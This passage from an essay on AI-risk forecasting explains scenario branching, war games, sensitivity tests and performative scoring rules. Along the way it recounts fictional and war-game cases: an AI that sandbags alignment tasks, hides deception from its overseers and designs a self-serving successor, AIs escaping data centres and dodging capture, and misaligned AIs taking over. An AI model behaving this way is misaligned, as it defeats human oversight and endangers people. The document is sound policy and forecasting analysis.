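The 19.0% at the start of this section assumes that society either races for all five years or is cautious for all five. If society instead has a separate 30% chance of racing each year, the risk is 19.5%. The two assumptions give similar totals but very different forecasts once people have started to react.

Suppose society races in the first two years and no catastrophe happens. The risk over the remaining three years is 35.8% if the direction is permanent, but only 17.2% if it can change every year. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more of them later, which is weak evidence that the direction lasts. Anthropic's move from loosening its safety framework to delaying its next model suggests that the direction can change.

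## Branching a scenario on government reaction

A forecaster who has no credible equation for whether a government will race or hold back can instead write a scenario and split it at the moment the government decides. That moment is the *branch point*, and each version of what follows is a branch.

### Placing the branch point

A good branch point is a decision that particular people have the power to make, at a time when they could plausibly go either way. Everything before it must be the same in every branch, including the technology, the evidence, the position of rivals and how dangerous the AI actually is. If the writer changes any of these along with the decision, readers can't tell what the decision achieved.

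In the five-year example, suppose alarming evidence surfaces at the end of the third year. The risk is 11.3% if the government then imposes a full-strength response and 28.0% if it does nothing. If the writer also assumes that the untreated hazard levels off at 4% in the branch with the response, the risk there falls to 8.3%. Only part of the drop from 28.0% to 8.3% is due to the government, because the leveling off would have lowered the risk to 14.2% without any response.

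To combine the branches into one estimate, the forecaster needs a probability for each. The branches can't overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. Without probabilities, the first two branches show only that the risk lies between 11.3% and 28.0%. The forecaster also needs a branch for futures in which the evidence never surfaces and nobody faces the decision.

### AI 2027: one vote, two endings

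*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) branches in October 2027, when a fictional American company, OpenBrain, relies on an AI called Agent-4 for its research. Safety researchers have found inconclusive evidence against Agent-4. It does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal workings also pick up signs of deception and AI takeover that the task doesn't explain.

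A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, prompting a public backlash. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. A Chinese competitor is two months behind.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| Safety work | Quick fixes make the warning signs go away | Outside experts join, prove that Agent-4 has been lying and shut it down |
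| Next AI | Agent-5, which Agent-4 designs to serve its own interests | Safer-1, which is less capable but reasons in readable English |
| Other US companies | Keep competing | Sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain under government pressure |
| Deal with China | Two misaligned AIs agree on a successor that serves them both | An aligned American AI bargains with a misaligned Chinese one |
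| Result | AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 | People survive, and a small group controls the AIs |

The evidence, the public anger and Agent-4's hidden goals are the same in both branches, and only two of the ten votes change sides. Someone following opinion polls or news coverage could not have predicted the result.

But the endings of AI 2027 differ in more than the committee's vote. In the slowdown ending, researchers also find a working training method within about three months. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted to show what success would look like. They therefore left out the case where the committee slows down and the safety work still fails. They also left out the case where nobody catches Agent-4, although they call this very plausible in a footnote.

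A forecaster needs a probability for each of these steps. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance the evidence surfaces, a 40% chance the committee then slows down, and a 50% chance the safety work then succeeds. The slowdown ending has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%, even though it is one of only two endings.

AXRP's host pointed out that the writers considered the race ending more likely, and Lifland didn't dispute it. He gave no figure, but agreed that people in the slowdown ending are luckier than they should expect to be. The team had tried to write a slowdown that would succeed even if alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. Their failure is some evidence that a long slowdown is unlikely, though it could also reflect the limits of the writers' imagination.

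A scenario that follows the most likely outcome at every step would contain too few shocks, and so too few occasions for governments to change course. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52%, but a writer who picks the likelier outcome each month will never include it.

### AI 2040: Plan A and its alternatives

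In July 2026, the team released its next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about the long slowdown it couldn't write in 2025. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project describes it in the announcement, *AI 2040*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

In the timeline from *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business executives, the US president proposes international cooperation in 2029 and China accepts. Both countries stop new training runs while inspectors check each other's data centers. Research restarts in 2030, in public view and at a limited speed. By 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and governments hold it there while researchers work on alignment. In 2040 they cautiously let it advance toward superintelligence.

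The scenario also describes other plans the United States could choose in 2029. Five of the authors estimated how likely each plan is to happen, and Lifland estimated how likely each is to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI if someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The takeover risks in this table are 100% minus Lifland's estimates. The last column multiplies the takeover risk by the midpoint of the authors' range for the plan's likelihood.

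| Plan | What happens | Chance of the plan | Takeover risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 3–15% | 28% | 2.5% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI program and uses the extra lead for safety | 8–15% | 50% | 5.8% |
| C+ | The US buys time with domestic regulation | 8–25% | 55% | 9.1% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 60% | 9.0% |
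| D | Companies race at close to full speed | 25–50% | 75% | 28.1% |

Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development, is part of a residual category for which Lifland gave no takeover risk.

People often quote a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens and a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does. Both figures come from the episode summary for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo recorded in July 2026. The summary attributes the 5–20% to the authors and the 15% to Kokotajlo.

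Neither figure is settled. The 3–15% in the table comes from Hamamoto's article, last updated in October, which took it from the authors' own supplement. The summary's range may include looser versions of the plan, or the authors may have revised their numbers. According to the legal and security publication Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. The 15% is also about half of Lifland's 28%, perhaps partly because Lifland's figure covers attempts that go badly, while Kokotajlo's may assume that the plan is in place.

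### How little a good branch changes the total

The products in the table add up to 54.5%. The midpoints of the five plans' chances add up to only 89.5%, so the average takeover risk across these plans is 54.5 / 89.5, or about 61%. This figure is rough because it combines one author's risk estimates with the middle of five authors' ranges.

Plan A has by far the lowest risk, but it hardly affects the average. If Plan A were perfectly safe, the average would fall only to 58%. Lowering Plan D's risk from 75% to 65% would lower the average further, to about 57%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on the estimate for Plan D before the one for Plan A.

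The same arithmetic applies to any pair of branches. If the good branch has probability p and risk G, and the bad branch has risk B, then

total risk = p × G + (1 − p) × B = B − p × (B − G)

A good branch can therefore never lower the total by more than p × B, however well it turns out. With the two branches of the five-year example, where G is 11.3% and B is 28.0%, the totals are:

| Chance that the government responds | Five-year risk |
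|---|---|
| 0% | 28.0% |
| 5% | 27.2% |
| 10% | 26.3% |
| 20% | 24.7% |
| 50% | 19.7% |

If a government response has a 10% chance of happening, it would lower the total only to 25.9%, even if it removed all of the danger in the last two years. A detailed account of a successful treaty may reassure readers much more than that, but the added detail should reassure them less, because each additional event that has to happen makes the whole story less likely.

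### Scenarios that assume the reaction

The vote in *AI 2027* results from earlier events in the story. In other scenario sets, the writers choose the government's reaction at the start.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) leaves out new action by that government but varies how far countries cooperate. The method dates from 2023, when officials picked five major uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, giving 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 update has six uncertainties, including global cooperation. The writers therefore chose the level of cooperation directly, without needing a warning or incident to cause it.

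In the Augmented Growth scenario, international standards keep AI mostly secure. In Take-Off, a race takes priority over safety, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. AI is also far more capable in Take-Off, so the difference in risk can't be attributed to cooperation alone. The two scenarios also don't branch from a shared past.

The report gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios, and a forecaster couldn't simply assign them. The scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, and the real future may combine several or move from one to another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. The overlap is acceptable in a tool for testing policies, but to estimate the risk of catastrophe, a forecaster would have to redefine the scenarios to remove it.

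Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, produced a set of five plans that is closer to a forecast (Greenblatt, 2025). Each plan assumes a different amount of political will. Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does the work, and in Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The estimated risk of AI takeover rises from 7% in Plan A to 75% in Plan E.

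| Scenario set | Is government reaction an outcome or an assumption? | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | An outcome in the race ending; in the slowdown ending, chosen to make success possible | None for the endings |
| *AI 2040* | An assumption in each plan, with predicted effects | Chance and takeover risk of most plans |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | An assumption, with no new action by the UK | None |
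| Greenblatt's five plans | An assumption about political will | Takeover risk from 7% to 75% |

Greenblatt gives 7% for a ten-year slowdown, a quarter of the 28% Lifland gives for a similar plan. The plans differ in detail, but the gap suggests that forecasters who agree on what governments do can still disagree widely about how much it helps.

### What players do in war games

In a tabletop exercise, or war game, players take the roles of governments, companies and sometimes the AIs, so the scenario's writer doesn't decide how each of them reacts. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the AI Futures Project had run about 100 of these exercises. Most begin a few months before AI automates AI research. Players do what they think their character would do, over six or seven turns that cover about a year. The person playing the AIs decides whether the AIs are aligned.

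The United States and China usually race each other, as do the American companies, while the president struggles with the companies for power. The public is angry but rarely achieves much. National leaders often let the situation get extreme, then abruptly reverse course and cooperate to shut everything down, usually too late. The reversal typically follows a specific incident, such as an AI escaping from a data center.

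About four games ended in much the same position. An AI had escaped, which prompted an international agreement that left most of the world's data centers off. One or both superpowers had a small secret project, and the escaped AI was moving between collections of laptops to avoid capture. Time ran out before anyone could see who would win.

The response function of these players is a step with a very high threshold. In the five-year example, a full-strength response that starts only in the fifth year still leaves a risk of 17.1%. A forecaster who used a smooth curve would assume that governments do much more in the early years than the players did.

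In about ten other games, the organizers stipulated that the United States and China had already informally agreed to something like Plan A. These games went much better on average, but in roughly two of them, governments restricted computing power without making research transparent. Researchers made little progress on alignment while the limits were in place, a new administration lifted them after an election, and misaligned AIs took over.

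The games are weak evidence about probabilities. Kokotajlo described patterns from memory and gave few counts. The organizers started the games near the end of the race, which leaves little time for a gradual response. The results also aren't independent support for *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and colleagues used about 25 such exercises to write it. The games are more useful for finding reactions a writer might not think of. In one, AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align their successors and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster.

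Real events can also change the odds before the branch point. In the same July interview, Kokotajlo judged that the AI behind the Hugging Face break-in had behaved worse than anything *AI 2027* depicted for 2026, which raises the risk in every branch. He also found the Trump administration more willing to confront AI companies than he had expected, which makes a government-imposed slowdown somewhat more likely.

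### Are the political reactions too convenient?

Critics object that scenario writers give governments whatever reactions the plot requires. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that only the race ending is realistic and that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement made a similar point about *AI 2040*. The scenario seems to assume that by 2028 politicians will see AI the way safety researchers do, as a race to superintelligence that is inseparable from relations with China. The commenter thought most politicians would treat AI and China as unrelated issues. An election fought over AI would also favor the simplest answer, which might be for the government to take over the companies. Plan B comes close, since it merges the major American labs into one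 project under the president, but in Plan A the companies stay private.

Other critics disagree about the technology, and more realistic politics wouldn't satisfy them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the whole scenario implausible and doesn't accept that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful.

Plan A is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it "a wish list", and Kokotajlo acknowledges that a major deal with China, much slower companies and fully transparent research are all unlikely. The fact that governments probably won't do these things is therefore not an objection to recommending them.

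The reply doesn't cover the whole scenario, though. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything apart from the main recommendations is a prediction of what would happen if people followed them, so critics can fairly ask whether voters and other governments would react as described. He has accepted one such correction, and now thinks the scenario should have had the United States regulate its own companies before approaching China, because that would be more plausible and a better strategy.

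The reply also helps *AI 2027* less, because its stated goal was predictive accuracy. *AI 2027* described its slowdown ending as neither a recommendation nor the expected outcome. But political decisions that suit the story can produce a disaster as easily as a success. In the race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause and most Americans want to negotiate, yet the president refuses because the United States is winning. A forecaster can reduce bias toward either outcome by setting the probability of each decision before writing its consequences.

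Describing an unlikely branch can still be worthwhile if the description makes that branch more likely. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Based on the figures in the table of plans, moving ten percentage points of probability from the race to Plan A would lower the average takeover risk by about five points, more than making Plan A perfectly safe would.

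## Testing how far the estimate depends on the response

Many of the numbers in a modeled response are guesses, whether the forecaster writes the response as an equation or as branches in a scenario. The forecaster can find out which guesses matter by changing them and rerunning the model. A sensible order is to vary one input at a time, vary several together, change the form of the response function, run the model on recent years, and then look for values at which the outcome flips.

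### One input at a time

The baseline here is the five-year example with a linear response, accurate perception, no lag and an effectiveness of 0.8, which gives a risk of 10.9%. If a full-strength response removes only 40% of the hazard instead of 80%, the risk rises to

1 − (0.9904 × 0.9816 × 0.9664 × 0.9456 × 0.904) = 1 − 0.803 = 19.7%

The table puts this next to the results of earlier calculations. Each row changes one thing.

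| Change from the baseline | Five-year risk | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sign: society races instead of being cautious | 37.8% | +26.9 |
| Perception: people see none of the danger | 28.0% | +17.1 |
| Shape: exponent of 0.5 instead of 1 | 21.4% | +10.5 |
| Effectiveness: 0.4 instead of 0.8 | 19.7% | +8.8 |
| Sign: a 30% chance that society races | 19.0% | +8.1 |
| Ceiling: the response can't exceed half strength | 18.4% | +7.5 |
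| Perception: people see half of the danger | 16.3% | +5.4 |
| Lag: one year | 16.3% | +5.4 |
| Shape: exponent of 2 instead of 1 | 7.7% | −3.2 |

The direction of the response has the largest effect, followed by perception, shape, effectiveness and lag. This ranking may not hold outside the example. It depends on how far each input moves, and a complete failure of perception is a much bigger change than a one-year lag. A two-year lag would give 22.2% and rank above halving the effectiveness.

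An input fails the test if moving it across its plausible range would change the decision that depends on the forecast. Suppose a government would intervene only if the risk were above 15%. Every row except the last crosses that threshold, so the 10.9% isn't enough to decide whether to intervene. Jackson and colleagues point out that an input that barely affects the result doesn't need to be very accurate.

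*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) applies this kind of test to a simulation of firms deciding whether to adopt AI, with and without insurance. It changes seven parts of the model, including how strongly firms panic and how long they remember losses. Insurance raised adoption in all fourteen checks, by 3.85 to 12.59 percentage points, so the direction of the effect looks much more reliable than its size. The checks all used the same random seed and changed one factor at a time, so they can't rule out a reversal when two factors change together.

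### Several inputs together

The effect of one input often depends on the others. This table combines two values of effectiveness, two lags and three exponents.

| Exponent | Effectiveness 0.8, no lag | 0.8, one-year lag | 0.4, no lag | 0.4, one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 23.3% | 24.7% | 25.7% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 16.3% | 19.7% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 19.2% |

Without a lag, halving the effectiveness adds more than ten points when the exponent is 2 but only about three when it is 0.5. A forecaster who tested effectiveness with only one exponent could easily misjudge its importance.

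With the linear response, the lag and the lower effectiveness add 5.4 and 8.8 points separately but only 11.3 points together, because delaying a weaker response makes less difference. *Shapley values* divide the joint effect among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the forecaster could change them. This gives about 7 points for effectiveness and 4 for the lag. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. In this example, effectiveness matters more than the lag for all three exponents, which shows that the model is consistent but not that it is correct.

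Larger models have too many combinations of inputs for a table. Five inputs form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. Murray and colleagues draw the inputs from distributions they fit to experts' estimates.

Modelers usually draw each input independently, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A political system that passes laws late may also pass weak ones. Suppose there is an even chance of a one-year lag and an even chance that effectiveness is 0.4. The worst result in the linear row, 22.2%, then occurs in a quarter of the runs if the two are independent and in half if they always occur together. A simulation fails this test if its conclusion depends on an undefended assumption that the inputs are independent.

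### A different functional form

Drawing more random inputs won't reveal an error in the form of the response function. Earlier, power laws, logistic curves and a curve that levels off gradually all fitted the same single observation but gave risks from 7.7% to 21.4%. When forms that fit the evidence equally well lead to different decisions, the forecaster has to publish the range.

The same problem affects forecasts of the technology. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes that AI's time horizon grows superexponentially, with each doubling easier than the last. Switching to exponential growth while keeping Kokotajlo's other settings delayed the Automated Coder date by five years, to 2034. Changes to how the team modeled AI progress also shifted its forecast more than new data did. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues cited disagreement about the trend's shape as one reason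 to try other measures, such as coding uplift and revenue.

### A hindcast

A modeler can fit a response function to events up to the end of 2024, then compare its output for 2025 and 2026 with what governments and developers did. A function whose output always rises with danger fails this test for US federal policy, which weakened as AI became more capable, but does better for state laws. The failure helps the modeler find a missing input, in this case elections.

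Passing the test would be weak evidence, because most of the record comes from only three events. AI also became steadily more capable over the period, so the record can't show how quickly caution fades when danger falls. *Collective impact of opinion formation on agent-based epidemic dynamics* (2026) has a similar limit. It fitted a response exponent to infections and recoveries in Italy during the two weeks before the first COVID-19 lockdown, and found that people's reaction accelerated instead of building gradually. Infections were rising throughout that time, so the fit reveals little about what people do once infections fall.

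The hindcast should test the response itself as well as its results. According to *Unraveling the role of adapting risk perception during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023), epidemiologists often don't check their models of behavior against real data, or check them only against case numbers. The paper compared its model with data on people's movements in nine European countries before connecting it to a model of infections. For AI, the equivalent is comparing the predicted dates of laws and lengths of pauses with the real ones.

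Forecasters have already graded predictions about the technology in this way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they revised this to about 75% as more data came in. The original grade would also have been 75% if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, so a forecaster should choose the averaging rule before seeing the results.

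The AI Futures Model did badly on a later check. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, which moved the predicted arrival of AI that can replace human researchers to early 2027. Filtering the simulations this way is reasonable if the model was sound and an unlikely outcome happened, but if the model's structure was wrong, the remaining simulations may match the data for the wrong reasons. The team looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

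### Values at which the outcome flips

Some inputs hardly matter until they reach a critical value. In the five-year example, the risk is 17.1% if the threshold for a full-strength response is a hazard of 16%. If the threshold is 17%, the response never starts and the risk is 28.0%. A modeler who tested only thresholds of 18%, 20% and 25% would see no effect and could conclude that the threshold doesn't matter.

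Feedback can flip a model's outcome even without an explicit threshold. In *A Dynamical Framework for Modeling Fear of Infection and Frustration* (2020), people keep their distance because they fear infection and stop because they get frustrated. The same equations produce either a controlled or an uncontrolled outbreak, depending on the settings. In UC Davis' *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change*, Moore says that small changes in the political system's responsiveness can sometimes set off a cascade of feedbacks that drastically changes emissions over the century.

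To find a flip, the modeler can start with one value on each side of it and keep halving the interval between them. In the linear example, the critical effectiveness for the government that intervenes above 15% is about 0.62. If the plausible range for effectiveness is 0.4 to 0.8, the critical value lies within it and the forecast fails the test. The modeler should then report the result on each side of the critical value and the probability that effectiveness falls on that side.

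### What feedback does to the average and the spread

A response changes the effect that uncertainty about the technology has on the estimate. Suppose the untreated hazards in the five-year example could be half as large every year, or twice as large, while the response stays linear, with accurate perception and no lag.

| Untreated hazards | No response | Caution | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 14.7% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
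| As before | 28.0% | 10.9% | 37.8% |
| Twice as large | 50.6% | 15.8% | 67.3% |

If people are sure to be cautious and act in time, feedback lowers the average risk and narrows its range, because greater danger provokes a stronger response. The risk then varies by only about 7 points, compared with 36 when nobody responds.

If society might race instead, the risk could be anywhere from 8.4% to 67.3%, a wider range than with no response. The average can still fall, for example from 31.1% with no response to 20.6% if each row is equally likely and there is a 30% chance of racing. A forecaster who published only the average would show a lower risk but omit that the worst case had become worse.

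Feedback can also split the results into two groups. With the original hazards, the risk is 10.9% if society is cautious and 37.8% if it races, so the 19.0% average doesn't match the risk in either case.

The response does little if the danger arrives suddenly. Suppose the hazard is almost zero for four years and 28.0% in the fifth. A response with a one-year lag comes too late, and the five-year risk stays at 28.0%. When the same total risk builds up gradually, the lagged response lowers it to 16.3%. Even a response without a lag fails if nobody sees the danger. If most of the risk comes from futures like that, estimating their probability better would improve the forecast more than refining the response function.

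### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published warning may not come true because it prompts people to be more cautious. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, but they also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer toward good futures. If that conversation leads governments to slow AI down, the scenario will look less accurate because it influenced them.

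*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a correct forecast as one that matches what happens after it is published. Such a forecast may not exist. Suppose a government imposes a full-strength response for all five years if the published risk is above 15%, and otherwise does nothing. Any published figure above 15% then leads to a risk of 6.1%, and any other figure leads to a risk of 28.0%, so no published figure can be correct. In the earlier example, 19.8% stayed correct after publication only because the government's response rose smoothly with the published figure.

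Boeken and colleagues' remedy is to publish a separate forecast for each response. The risk is 28.0% if the government does nothing and 6.1% if it acts, and both statements stay true whatever the government decides. This works only if the forecast affects the risk solely through the government's decision. If developers also read it and become more careful, the risk without government action falls below 28.0%, and the forecaster also has to specify what developers do.

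Someone scoring these forecasts should ignore the one whose condition didn't occur. If the government acts and no catastrophe follows, that outcome isn't evidence against the 28.0% forecast. The forecaster should also give a probability that the government will act, so that others can score the political prediction separately.

Ordinary scoring can still reward dishonesty. The *Brier score* penalizes a forecast by the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true risk is p, an honest forecaster's average penalty is p × (1 − p), or about 0.20 at the 28.0% risk without government action and 0.06 at the 6.1% risk with it. A forecaster who wants a low penalty therefore prefers the government to act. Publishing an exaggerated 80% for the case without action might prompt the government to act, and then nobody would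 score the 80% because that case didn't occur. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) identifies this weakness of conditional forecasts, and Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that standard scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the outcome.

Better scoring rules exist for some cases. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for yes-or-no questions, a suitable rule can bring the answer that scores best arbitrarily close to one that stays correct after publication, if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. No such rule exists for questions with more than two possible answers. For AI risk, it is probably more practical to have someone with no stake in the score check the reasoning behind the forecast for the scenario that does not occur.

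### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of extinction risk from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable record or theory for extinction caused by AI. In a 2022 tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower estimates from superforecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

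Track records can't resolve the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are both perfectly accurate, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart reliably by Brier score would take on the order of a trillion forecasts.

A responsive model makes part of this problem worse. Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models are snapshots that assume a fixed level of defense, and that adding response functions is feasible but substantially increases the number of inputs and the uncertainty. Waiting won't help much either, because five years without a catastrophe would only slightly favor the lower estimate. The probability of such a period is 89% if the five-year risk is 10.9% and 72% if it is 28.0%.

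Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the essay, is that a "no response" forecast has no natural baseline. Climate scientists can define a world in which nobody tries to limit warming, but AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. Two forecasters can still compare policies if they agree on an artificial baseline.

The case for explicit models rests mostly on such comparisons. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, argue that models can give different estimates of harm and still show the same measures helping most. In the table of combinations, with a starting effectiveness of 0.4 and a one-year lag, doubling the effectiveness lowers the risk more than removing the lag does for every exponent, although the starting risk varies from 19.2% to 25.7%. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the models differ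 more, and these all share the same hazards.

Explicit models also make it easier to find mistakes. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is much harder to disprove than a prediction of ten times more. But no model can include a danger that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate each scenario's probability and losses. A forecaster could use the same method for unexpected political reactions, with war games supplying the scenarios.

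Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare probability of extinction is a poor justification for restricting AI, and adding a response function doesn't change that. But their view that restrictions would probably increase the risk is also a prediction about how a response would work, so it needs evidence too. They accept forecasts of clearly defined milestones, which a responsive model can produce. For example, a forecast that a binding federal law will pass by the end of 2027 can be proved wrong soon enough for people to learn from it.

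### What to report

A forecaster who uses a responsive model should publish at least four things. For the five-year example, they would be:

- **The no-response figure:** 28%, with a statement of which safety work continues anyway.
- **The responsive figure:** 11%, if people are cautious.
- **The function behind it:** the response is ten times the hazard, up to full strength, with accurate perception, no lag and an effectiveness of 0.8.
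- **The range across forms:** 8% to 21% for power laws that fit the same observation.

If racing is plausible, the forecaster should include its probability and the 38% risk that would follow. Whole numbers are precise enough, since none of the inputs is accurate enough to justify a decimal place.

The forecaster should also list the evidence for each assumption and say what would change it. Workshop participants generally agreed that forecasters should update when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. A forecaster might update a response function after a new law, a change of government, or a serious incident that nobody acts on.
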